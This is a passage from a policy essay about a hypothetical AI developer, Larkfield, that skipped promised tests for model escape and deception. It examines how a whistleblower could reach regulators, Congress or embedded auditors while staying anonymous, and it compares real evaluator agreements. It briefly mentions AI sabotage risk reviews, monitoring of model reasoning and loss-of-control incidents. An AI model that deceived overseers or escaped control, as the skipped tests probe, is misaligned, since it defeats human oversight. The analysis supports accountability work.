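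Publication can also affect a right to sue. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Suppose Larkfield sold its models to a federal agency and falsely certified that it followed its safety framework. If a court put the government's loss at $10 million, Larkfield would owe three times that, or $30 million, plus penalties. If the government took over the woman's case, she would receive 15 to 25 per cent of the $30 million, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million. She would file the complaint under seal, and Larkfield would not see it for at least 60 days.

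But if a news outlet had already published substantially the same allegations, the court would generally have to dismiss her suit. This rule, the public disclosure bar, stops people from collecting rewards for information that was already public. It doesn't apply if the government opposes dismissal, or if she is an "original source". She would be one if she had voluntarily given the government her information before the story appeared. Otherwise, she would need independent knowledge that materially added to the story, and would have to give it to the government before suing. So if she talked to a reporter and the story ran before she went to the Justice Department, she would have to prove that she knew something important that the reporter had left out.

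An employee who reports only inside the company can also lose protection. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010 protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley covers internal reports by employees of listed companies, but they have only 180 days to file a complaint about retaliation, and the awards are smaller.

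If Larkfield's shares were publicly traded and it had told investors that it ran all its tests, the decision would give the woman a reason to tell the SEC before she told her manager. Larkfield would then lose the chance to correct the problem before a regulator heard of it. That would make the quiet settlements that Kurizaki's theory favours less likely, though a careful employee might report to both on the same day.

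### From a tip to the regulator's own evidence

If the Attorney General's office attached her copy of the memo to a court filing, Larkfield would know that one of six people had supplied it. The office could instead use its legal powers to demand records of every test the framework requires. Larkfield would then have to hand over the memo, and the office could use the company's copy in court.

Her copy would still let the office check whether Larkfield's reply was complete. If the memo was missing from the reply, investigators would know that somebody had withheld or destroyed it. They would have to word the demand carefully, since asking for "the March memo about the halfway tests" would give away almost as much as publishing it.

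Larkfield might infer a leak from the demand itself. Suppose it thinks there is a 2 per cent chance in any month that an employee has gone to the regulator, and that the regulator always responds with a demand for records. If the company otherwise receives such demands in only 0.5 per cent of months, the chance that a new one follows a leak is 80 per cent. If it receives routine demands in 10 per cent of months, the chance is only 17 per cent. A regulator can therefore protect future informants by regularly asking for records when it has no suspicion.

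The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel reached a similar conclusion in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an official who intervenes after every complaint, and only then, makes it easy for the accused to identify and punish whoever complained. Intervening somewhat less predictably makes informants harder to identify and can produce more useful reports. But this may also leave some true complaints without an immediate response, which would be hard to justify if the complaint was about a dangerous model with ten weeks of training left.

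Replacing the source of evidence can also be abused. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had passed on tips from wiretaps and informants, and that agents had learned to recreate the investigative trail to hide where the information came from. Defence lawyers objected that they couldn't challenge evidence whose origin they didn't know. A regulator can avoid this by telling the judge that it is withholding its informant's name, instead of inventing another explanation for its interest in Larkfield.

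### When the accused asks to see the evidence

If Larkfield contested a penalty, its lawyers would probably ask how the investigation began. American courts usually let the government withhold an informant's name. But the Supreme Court held in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) that the government cannot withhold the name when it is relevant and helpful to the defence, or essential to a fair decision. The woman has a good chance of staying anonymous if she only pointed investigators towards records they then obtained from Larkfield. If Larkfield had destroyed its copy of the memo and she was the only witness to its contents, the investigators might have to choose between naming her and dropping the case.

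Courts tend to accept more secrecy at the start of an investigation. In *Haralambous* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a magistrate could issue a search warrant based on police information withheld from the person searched. If that person challenged the warrant, the High Court could examine the secret material in a closed hearing, because the judges thought it made little sense for the reviewing court to see less than the magistrate had. Under a system like this, a regulator could search Larkfield's offices based on the memo, and a judge could review the grounds for the search without revealing them to the company.

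A lasting order usually requires more. In 2001 a United Nations committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets. He denied the allegations. The European Court of Justice ruled against the freeze in 2008 because the EU had given him no reasons for it. The Commission then sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept the freeze in place.

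In its second judgment, known as Kadi II (2013), the court set out how judges should treat secret evidence:

1. The authority has to show that at least one of its reasons is well founded. The accused doesn't have to disprove them.
2. It need not produce everything it has, but it can't keep evidence secret from the judges and still rely on it.
3. The judges decide whether security really prevents the accused from seeing the material. If it doesn't and the authority still refuses to disclose it, they ignore it.
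4. If secrecy is justified, they may have the accused given a summary. They then consider how far his inability to answer the full evidence reduces its value.

Kadi won because one allegation was too vague and the authorities produced no evidence for the others. The UN had passed on its conclusions without the underlying information, so the Commission had nothing to show the judges, even in private. A regulator that received only a foreign service's conclusion about Larkfield would be in the same position.

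The judgment also suggests a way to protect a source. Because one well-supported reason can be enough to uphold an order, a regulator could base its order on the missing test records and leave out anything that only the woman could have told it. The regulator would lose the more dramatic parts of its case, such as the head of training's motive, but might not need them.

American courts have taken a somewhat similar approach. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, though the government could withhold classified material. A memo from a private developer isn't classified, so an American court might protect the woman's secrets less well than the foreign service's.

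### The proof demanded by Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026. A company spokesperson called it "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Under the draft, to block a model's release or use, the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

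Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these thresholds mirror California's laws. But SB 53 uses them to define what developers must plan for and what employees may report. The draft would use them to limit when the government can step in, and would also require the risk to be imminent.

According to Wiblin, the Commerce Secretary would have to prove to the court in Washington that no less restrictive measure would work. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the draft as requiring the court to decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require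 the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

The memo would fall far short of this standard. It proves that Larkfield didn't look for signs of escape or deception, but a court would want evidence that the model was about to cause a disaster. Tests are the most likely source of such evidence, so a developer that skipped them would be harder to stop than one that ran them and recorded an alarming result. Larkfield could also argue, correctly, that an order to run the two tests would be enough.

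The draft would also make it harder to keep a source secret. A judge who has to decide everything afresh, instead of deferring to the regulator's expert conclusion, needs to see more of the evidence, and Larkfield would have more to challenge. Each renewal of the 45-day order would then carry a new risk of exposing the source.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it couldn't be so high that nobody ever did. He compared the procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety, and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model that a company was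 using only internally.

There is a serious argument for a demanding standard. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, whose comments appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks it might make some sense to weaken emergency powers if one doesn't trust the executive to use them responsibly. Secret evidence strengthens this worry. An administration that disliked Larkfield could claim to have a confidential informant, and if judges deferred to it, outsiders might never find out whether the informant existed.

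But a court can prevent this without demanding full proof at the start. As thezvi points out, the workplace safety law that Cimino cited lets the government obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. A judge could review the memo privately, halt Larkfield's run for ten days and order the company to produce its test records. Any longer order would depend on those records, which Larkfield could see and contest. A malicious official could still delay the company by ten days, so the law should probably make the government pay for an unjustified halt.

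The draft could also affect the woman's protection indirectly. It would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and Cimino said it would leave state whistleblower laws in place. But it would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If that removed SB 53's rule that companies must follow their published frameworks, she could still report violations of state law, but what Larkfield did might no longer be a violation. Her protection might then depend on whether the federal law also made it illegal to break a published plan.

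State courts are another possible route to an order. Calvin argues that the draft would take away their existing general powers to restrain a defendant. Wiblin says the clause about states halting models is not connected to the part that overrides state law, so as written the states would keep that power, though he doubts this was the intention. According to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Such a lawsuit lets a state demand internal documents, which could expose a skipped test without a leak.

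Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different position in a November 30 essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed requiring companies to assess risks before they train powerful models and letting the government block models it considers unsafe. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that he also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. If Larkfield had to produce a satisfactory assessment before it could continue, the government would only have to ask for the assessment, not prove that the model was dangerous, and it could use the memo to decide when to ask.

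### Taking it to Congress

Congress can publicise a complaint and demand answers, but it can't fine Larkfield or order it to stop. A committee can hear a witness in private, though its members are politicians who may gain from repeating what they hear.

On October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about its dismissal of three researchers and its security incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked 11 sets of questions, to be answered by November 13. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

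A legislator can use evidence that has already leaked. The letter cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings, and the lawmakers could point to the omission because the warnings later became public.

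They asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared and with whom. A full answer would help Congress judge whether the dismissals were fair, but it might also expose people who received information in confidence. A committee that wants to protect sources would do better to ask about the company's tests.

The members of Congress who wrote the October letter belonged to the minority party and could not compel OpenAI to answer. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. From January, the chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which legally require people or companies to provide documents or testimony. If Larkfield's remaining ten weeks began on December 1, its run would end about five weeks after the new Congress convened. New chairs might not have hired their staff by then. A cross-party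 group of House members has also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to respond quickly to incidents, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

The Constitution protects members of Congress for what they say in their legislative work, but it doesn't extend the same protection to their sources. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be questioned about it. The government prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, but a judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct.

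The woman at Larkfield hasn't leaked military secrets, and section 1102.5 also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an inquiry. She should still check that an inquiry exists before giving anything to a sympathetic congressman's office. A hearing can count as a public disclosure under the False Claims Act, so if she is considering a lawsuit, she would need to inform the Justice Department first.

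### Where the six could take the memo

She would be sensible to start with a lawyer, who can receive the memo in confidence and deal with officials without giving her name. The lawyer would need to find out whether she counts as a covered employee. If only two of the six are covered, a complaint describing its author as a covered employee would let Larkfield narrow its suspects to those two.

Larkfield's internal channel is the quickest way to reach somebody who can order the tests. SB 53 requires the company to accept anonymous reports and update the reporter monthly, so she would receive perhaps two updates before the run ended. She could report that the test results are missing from the engineers' schedule without mentioning the memo. A report would still give the company a chance to rewrite its framework or delete records, so she should use this channel first only if she trusts the people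 who run it.

The Attorney General is the better choice if she doesn't. The office can punish Larkfield's breach, her report is exempt from California's public records law, and investigators can obtain the memo from the company. A demand for test records might worry Larkfield more than the penalty, because a false reply would be a further violation and the company wouldn't know what the office already had. If she sent the memo this week and the office issued its demand within two weeks, Larkfield could still have eight weeks of training left in which to run the tests.

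A colleague in Dublin could send the same facts to the AI Office, which can ask for more information and impose a much larger fine. If both authorities asked for test records, Larkfield would find it harder to tell where the first complaint had come from, as long as they didn't both ask for the same unusual document on the same day.

The SEC and the Justice Department are useful only if Larkfield misled its investors or a federal customer. Either route might bring her a reward, but neither is likely to produce a decision in ten weeks. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department seek a halt, but the memo would not be enough to get one. Congress could ask Larkfield an awkward question sooner than a court could rule, but it might have to wait until January to insist on an answer.

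The foreign service has less to gain from any of these channels. No whistleblower law protects its sensor, and the sensor's readings provide no evidence about the skipped tests. The service could pass the estimate of the run's size to the AI Office, which would want to know whether Larkfield had declared a model above 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office could then ask Larkfield for the exact figure without mentioning electricity.

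If the woman eventually went to a newspaper, she would have little legal protection in California. If she had reported to the government first, she could keep some of what that had gained her by telling the newspaper only that an investigation had begun. Larkfield could not trace that information to her as easily as it could trace the memo, because its lawyers, the investigators and everyone who had gathered the records would also know about the investigation.

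## Auditors inside the laboratory: what they may see, say and refuse to endorse

Larkfield may already have an outside auditor in its offices who could find the missing tests without a leak. Several developers now let such auditors read internal documents, question staff and publish an opinion. These auditors do part of the job that Carnegie and Carson wanted an international body to do, since they examine secret evidence and publish only their conclusions. But they have no legal right to be there, and work under a contract with the company they are assessing, which also limits what they may tell anybody afterwards.

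An auditor's leverage comes mostly from its power to withhold endorsement, which matters when a developer wants to tell customers or legislators that an independent expert accepts its safety claims. A refusal may hurt the developer if the auditor can explain it, but outsiders may never notice it if the contract stops the auditor from giving its reasons or revealing that an assessment took place.

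### From a secret file to a public verdict

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the review was done. Anthropic had written a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. On August 20, 2025, it gave a small team at METR the complete report and the version it planned to publish. METR also received a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and some data from earlier tests.

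METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on. One was that the company had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning. Anthropic answered in confidence. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had done only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

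Anthropic first told METR that there was negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR followed up by asking for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers, but it could tell readers that this had happened. A reporter with a genuine leaked copy of the first answer would have had no easy way to find out that it was probably wrong.

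Commenting on drafts also gave METR some private influence. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues. In the end, METR agreed that the risk was low.

METR also told the public whether to trust Anthropic's redactions. It considered how much they covered, whether the stated reasons were good, whether they balanced trade secrets and transparency fairly, and whether they mattered to any remaining disagreement. METR (2026) applied the same four criteria to Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Readers of either report have to rely on METR's word about the redacted passages, rather than on Anthropic's.

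### What a contract can take away

A redaction right is a developer's contractual power to remove material from an auditor's public report. METR's non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic required that Anthropic be able to check the 2025 review for confidential information. METR thought this was reasonable, and Anthropic changed nothing. Whether an auditor may tell readers that material was removed matters a great deal, because otherwise they could mistake a report missing its most worrying findings for a complete one and would not know to treat its verdict with more caution.

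A consent requirement is stronger because it can let the developer block a whole report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

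Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. At Larkfield, where nearly everything about the training run is confidential, such an ordinary-sounding clause could let the company stop evaluators from publishing that it skipped two tests.

An attestation is a company's formal statement that something is true. METR used its checklist to ask for attestations about matters it couldn't inspect directly. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish the finding independently. This prevents a public accusation from resting on one engineer's mistake. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, it reveals to OpenAI what an employee may have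 said.

An auditor with the right to describe its own limits can say publicly what it couldn't see and which questions it couldn't answer as a result. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers this right an essential part of its agreement. It lets an auditor refuse to endorse a claim without revealing any secret, by explaining that the company didn't let it check.

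#### Leaving without an announcement

A silent exit lets a developer leave an assessment without anyone announcing it. This makes joining less risky, so more developers may agree to start. But developers with the worst results have the most reason to use it.

Suppose 20 of 100 developers are careless. Forty developers, including 8 careless ones, begin an assessment and receive private reports, after which 6 careless and 2 careful developers leave. If the auditor names the 8 that left, outsiders know that each has a 75 per cent chance of being careless. If the auditor says nothing, outsiders can't distinguish those 8 from the 60 that never took part, and only 26 per cent of the combined 68 are careless.

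There are few frontier developers, so it is easy to notice when one is missing from a list of companies that completed an audit. But the list alone doesn't show whether that company declined, left or was never invited. An auditor could solve most of this problem by announcing the participants at the start, though some nervous developers would then stay away and not receive even a private report.

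### Five agreements

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed several companies together. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, names the four participants as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

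From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

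Anthropic offered METR much better terms in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

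These terms don't apply to all of Anthropic's auditors. The company is creating three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. So when a developer says an independent auditor has examined its model, it helps to know which tier the auditor was in.

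On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising them source code, training data, saved copies of models and discussions with the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main terms. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

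Apollo's six assessors will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can speak only to employees OpenAI authorises, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest candidates.

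The following table compares these terms. For November 2026 it gives Apollo's, which are the most detailed.

| Agreement | Access | Who may redact | May the auditor describe redactions? | Is consent to publish needed? | May the auditor go to a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal papers, written answers, staff interviews | Anthropic | Yes, without revealing confidential content | Anthropic reviewed the text for confidential information | No right mentioned |
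| METR and four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | Each company, for its own information | No rule mentioned | Yes, for non-public information | No right mentioned |
| METR, Redwood and OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI | Not independently | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | No right mentioned |
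| METR and Anthropic, October 2026 | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and it may dispute them | No | No right mentioned |
| Apollo and OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models and data, and authorised staff | OpenAI, for confidential information | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions | An attestation for employees' statements, unless Apollo can establish the finding itself | No right mentioned |

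The accounts of these agreements focus on what auditors may tell the public. The contracts may allow auditors to approach a regulator even without an explicit right to do so, and confidentiality agreements generally can't block a subpoena. But an auditor that volunteered a developer's secrets to an official would risk being sued and losing its access, even if some of the whistleblower protections in the previous section covered its staff. A clause permitting confidential reports of suspected violations to regulators would remove most of the doubt about whether auditors may make them.

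ITPro reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, in the same month that the company announced the four agreements. Any assessor now working at OpenAI could come across evidence that the state would want.

### Three employees who dealt with outsiders

An auditor also needs employees who will talk to it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had already promised evaluators "employee-like access" but had not yet signed the November agreements. Korbak was METR's contact at the company. He and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

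OpenAI accused the three of giving confidential information to an unnamed outside safety organisation, and denied firing them for raising concerns. Their disappearing chats with an outside researcher would have looked suspicious to an investigator, although many people use that setting for ordinary privacy.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account about a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They begin their defence with a leak to The Information, which had published an article about supposed new model architectures whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say they don't know who was. They add that the article damaged their attempt to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. They also mention a rumour about a shared memo written for the board, which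 they say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

On the contacts with outsiders, the letter gives a separate explanation for each person:

- Korbak says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood. The Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, the company was writing its rules as the work went on, and METR would not have trusted the process without close communication.
- Balesni was negotiating with people outside OpenAI about keeping models' reasoning readable. He says that he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
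- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked again for IT to remove her access.

These explanations come from people with an interest in clearing their names, but much of what they say is specific enough to check. OpenAI's IT department should have a record of Wang's requests. Balesni's managers know what he told them. The company could publish the rules it had in September for dealing with evaluators without exposing trade secrets. If those rules were as unsettled as the letter claims, it would be hard to show that Korbak knowingly broke them.

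Nobody has publicly shown who leaked the story about architectures, what the three gave to outsiders, or whether the executives who supported Balesni's project knew exactly what he was sharing. If the disappearing chats are gone, the researchers may have lost messages that would have helped them. There is also no proof that OpenAI dismissed them to weaken outside auditing, though the three worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access.

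#### Why an auditor's contacts attract suspicion

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, an employee who talks to auditors is easy to suspect after a leak. Suppose a secret has leaked from Larkfield, and each of the 400 staff who knew it is equally likely to have leaked it. Twenty of them regularly exchange messages with an auditor. The chance that the leaker is one of these twenty is only 5 per cent, but a security team would probably check them first.

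Larkfield would probably find something. If the rules are vague and each of the 20 has a 30 per cent chance of having sent at least one questionable message, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of them has. Larkfield might then dismiss someone who broke a minor rule and believe it had found the leaker. The other 380 would be less likely to face the same search because they sent fewer messages to outsiders.

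Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreements do this, though probably not in the way they intended. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Approved employees have some protection against accusations of unauthorised contact, but anyone else who wants to speak privately to Apollo has less protection than before, because Apollo has to tell the company.

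Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to Slack. She values such conversations because employees can tell an auditor what it has overlooked. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Korbak called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz agrees that the agreements fall short of the promise, but he considers the assessors credible and is glad the programme exists at all.

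### Testing the contracts at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield had let an auditor in under each of the five agreements, and the woman wanted to use the auditor to get the missing tests run.

Under the 2025 terms, the auditor could add a request to its checklist that Larkfield confirm it had run every test promised in its framework. The company would have to admit that it hadn't, lie or refuse to answer. If it lied, the woman could volunteer for an interview and contradict it. But if only one employee was interviewed, as happened at Anthropic, any mention of an employee's contradictory account would identify her. The auditor would do better to ask for the test results and publish only that it hadn't received them. Larkfield might still claim that their absence was confidential. METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that the publication review was not for approving conclusions, but that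 would be hard to enforce against a less cooperative company.

The May 2026 terms would let the auditor describe the problem fully in its private report. Larkfield could then withhold approval to disclose it. The auditor would still write the public report and could give Larkfield a poor overall verdict, but readers wouldn't know why.

The summer pilot would help her least. The 61-page report would tell Larkfield's managers something that at least one of them already knew, and the company could remove the point from the public summary. The auditor would have no independent right to disclose that anything was missing. An escort might also see her talking to the auditor.

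Under Anthropic's October agreement, the auditor could look at the engineers' schedule itself, see that the halfway tests were missing, and publish that fact without Larkfield's approval, because a skipped test isn't customer data or model architecture. If the head of training had written the memo to get legal advice, Larkfield could argue that it was privileged. But privilege generally protects the communication with the lawyer, not the underlying fact, and the auditor wouldn't need the memo to show that the tests were missing.

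She would also be safer speaking to this auditor. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. If Larkfield did the same, talking to the auditor would be normal. If the auditor's six staff could also open the memo, it would have 12 readers instead of 6, and Larkfield's uncertainty about who leaked it would rise from 2.6 bits to 3.6.

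Apollo's terms fall in between. Its assessment covers four claims about whether models try to subvert control. One of Larkfield's missing tests looks for deception in the model's reasoning, so it would probably be within scope. If the woman was on the approved list, she could tell the assessors that this test was missing. They would then have to find the gap in the records themselves or ask Larkfield for an attestation. If Larkfield declined, they could publish that it would not confirm whether it had run its promised tests. Outsiders would be unlikely to accept secrecy as an excuse, because Larkfield had already published its promise to run them.

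If she wasn't on the list, she could not safely approach the assessors. But they could help her without hearing from her if they routinely asked for the result of every test the framework requires, much as a regulator can hide a tip among routine demands.

#### A verdict that arrives after training

Timing is a problem under most of these agreements. METR published its 2025 review 69 days after receiving Anthropic's draft, and the summary of the summer pilot was published 72 days after the pilot ended. Larkfield's run finishes in 70 days, so a public verdict that took as long as either of these would arrive around when training ended.

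The auditor could object privately much sooner, by telling Larkfield's chief executive this week that it will not endorse the company's safety claims unless the tests take place. The chief executive may never have read the memo and might rather order two tests than explain why they weren't done. Kurizaki found this kind of private threat effective, and Larkfield can't dismiss an auditor as easily as an engineer. The threat works only if the auditor can eventually make its refusal public. If it could only leave silently, Larkfield could end the assessment and finish the run.

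A developer could also agree in advance that an auditor may publish a short notice if it finds that a promised test hasn't happened. The notice would need no technical detail, so checking it for secrets wouldn't take months. None of the five agreements is known to include such a clause, but a short notice would be more useful to the people at Larkfield than a longer report later.

### Dependence on access and fear of leaks

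Even a generous contract may not make an auditor independent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". They need the developer to invite them back. METR is unlikely to be short of money, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it can't buy access to a model if the developer refuses.

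METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report of their investigation into the Hugging Face attack. They edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted some non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

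The same investigation shows that auditors can get more access by insisting on it. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, the visit grew to six days over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. OpenAI needed the investigation to be credible, and obvious gaps would have made it less so.

Axelrod and Iliev's formula for the foreign service's sensor can also describe an auditor's access, because publishing a harsh report may end that access. Suppose that future access is worth 10, that value next year counts for 0.9 as much as value this year, and that the access has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if the auditor stays quiet but only 60 per cent if it publishes. Publishing then reduces the expected value of future access by 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.6) × 10, or 3.15. An auditor that considered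 only its long-term usefulness would keep quiet about any finding worth less than that. If a contract guaranteed another year of access whatever the auditor published, and so raised the chance of survival after publication to 85 per cent, the loss would fall to 0.9.

The calculation leaves out the auditor's reputation. If people later discovered that the auditor had kept quiet about a serious problem at Larkfield, they would put little trust in its next endorsement, so developers would have little use for it. An auditor with several clients therefore has more reason to be strict than one with a single client or one that hopes its client will buy it. Mowshowitz relays a report from The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for over $5 billion before agreeing to let it in as an assessor. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on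 its own, which is some evidence in Goodfire's favour.

#### How much do auditors add to the risk?

Developers also have good reasons to worry about embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. These evaluators learn things that rivals would pay a great deal for, and may work for one of them the next year. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier that year and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

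An auditor adds less to the risk of a leak when more people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. If 400 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 98.2 per cent, and adding six auditors would raise it only to 98.3 per cent. If six people know it, adding six auditors would nearly double the chance, from 5.9 to 11.4 per cent. Developers can therefore reasonably keep auditors away from a few closely held designs, but they have a weaker case for hiding what hundreds of employees discuss on Slack.

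Developers can also guard against theft without controlling what an auditor publishes. They have discussed having their employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Company laptops make copying harder. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group within METR. Anthropic's 2025 draft went to such a group before METR could share it with the rest of its core staff. Having employees watch the auditors protects trade secrets but can expose sources, because those employees would also see who talks to the auditors.

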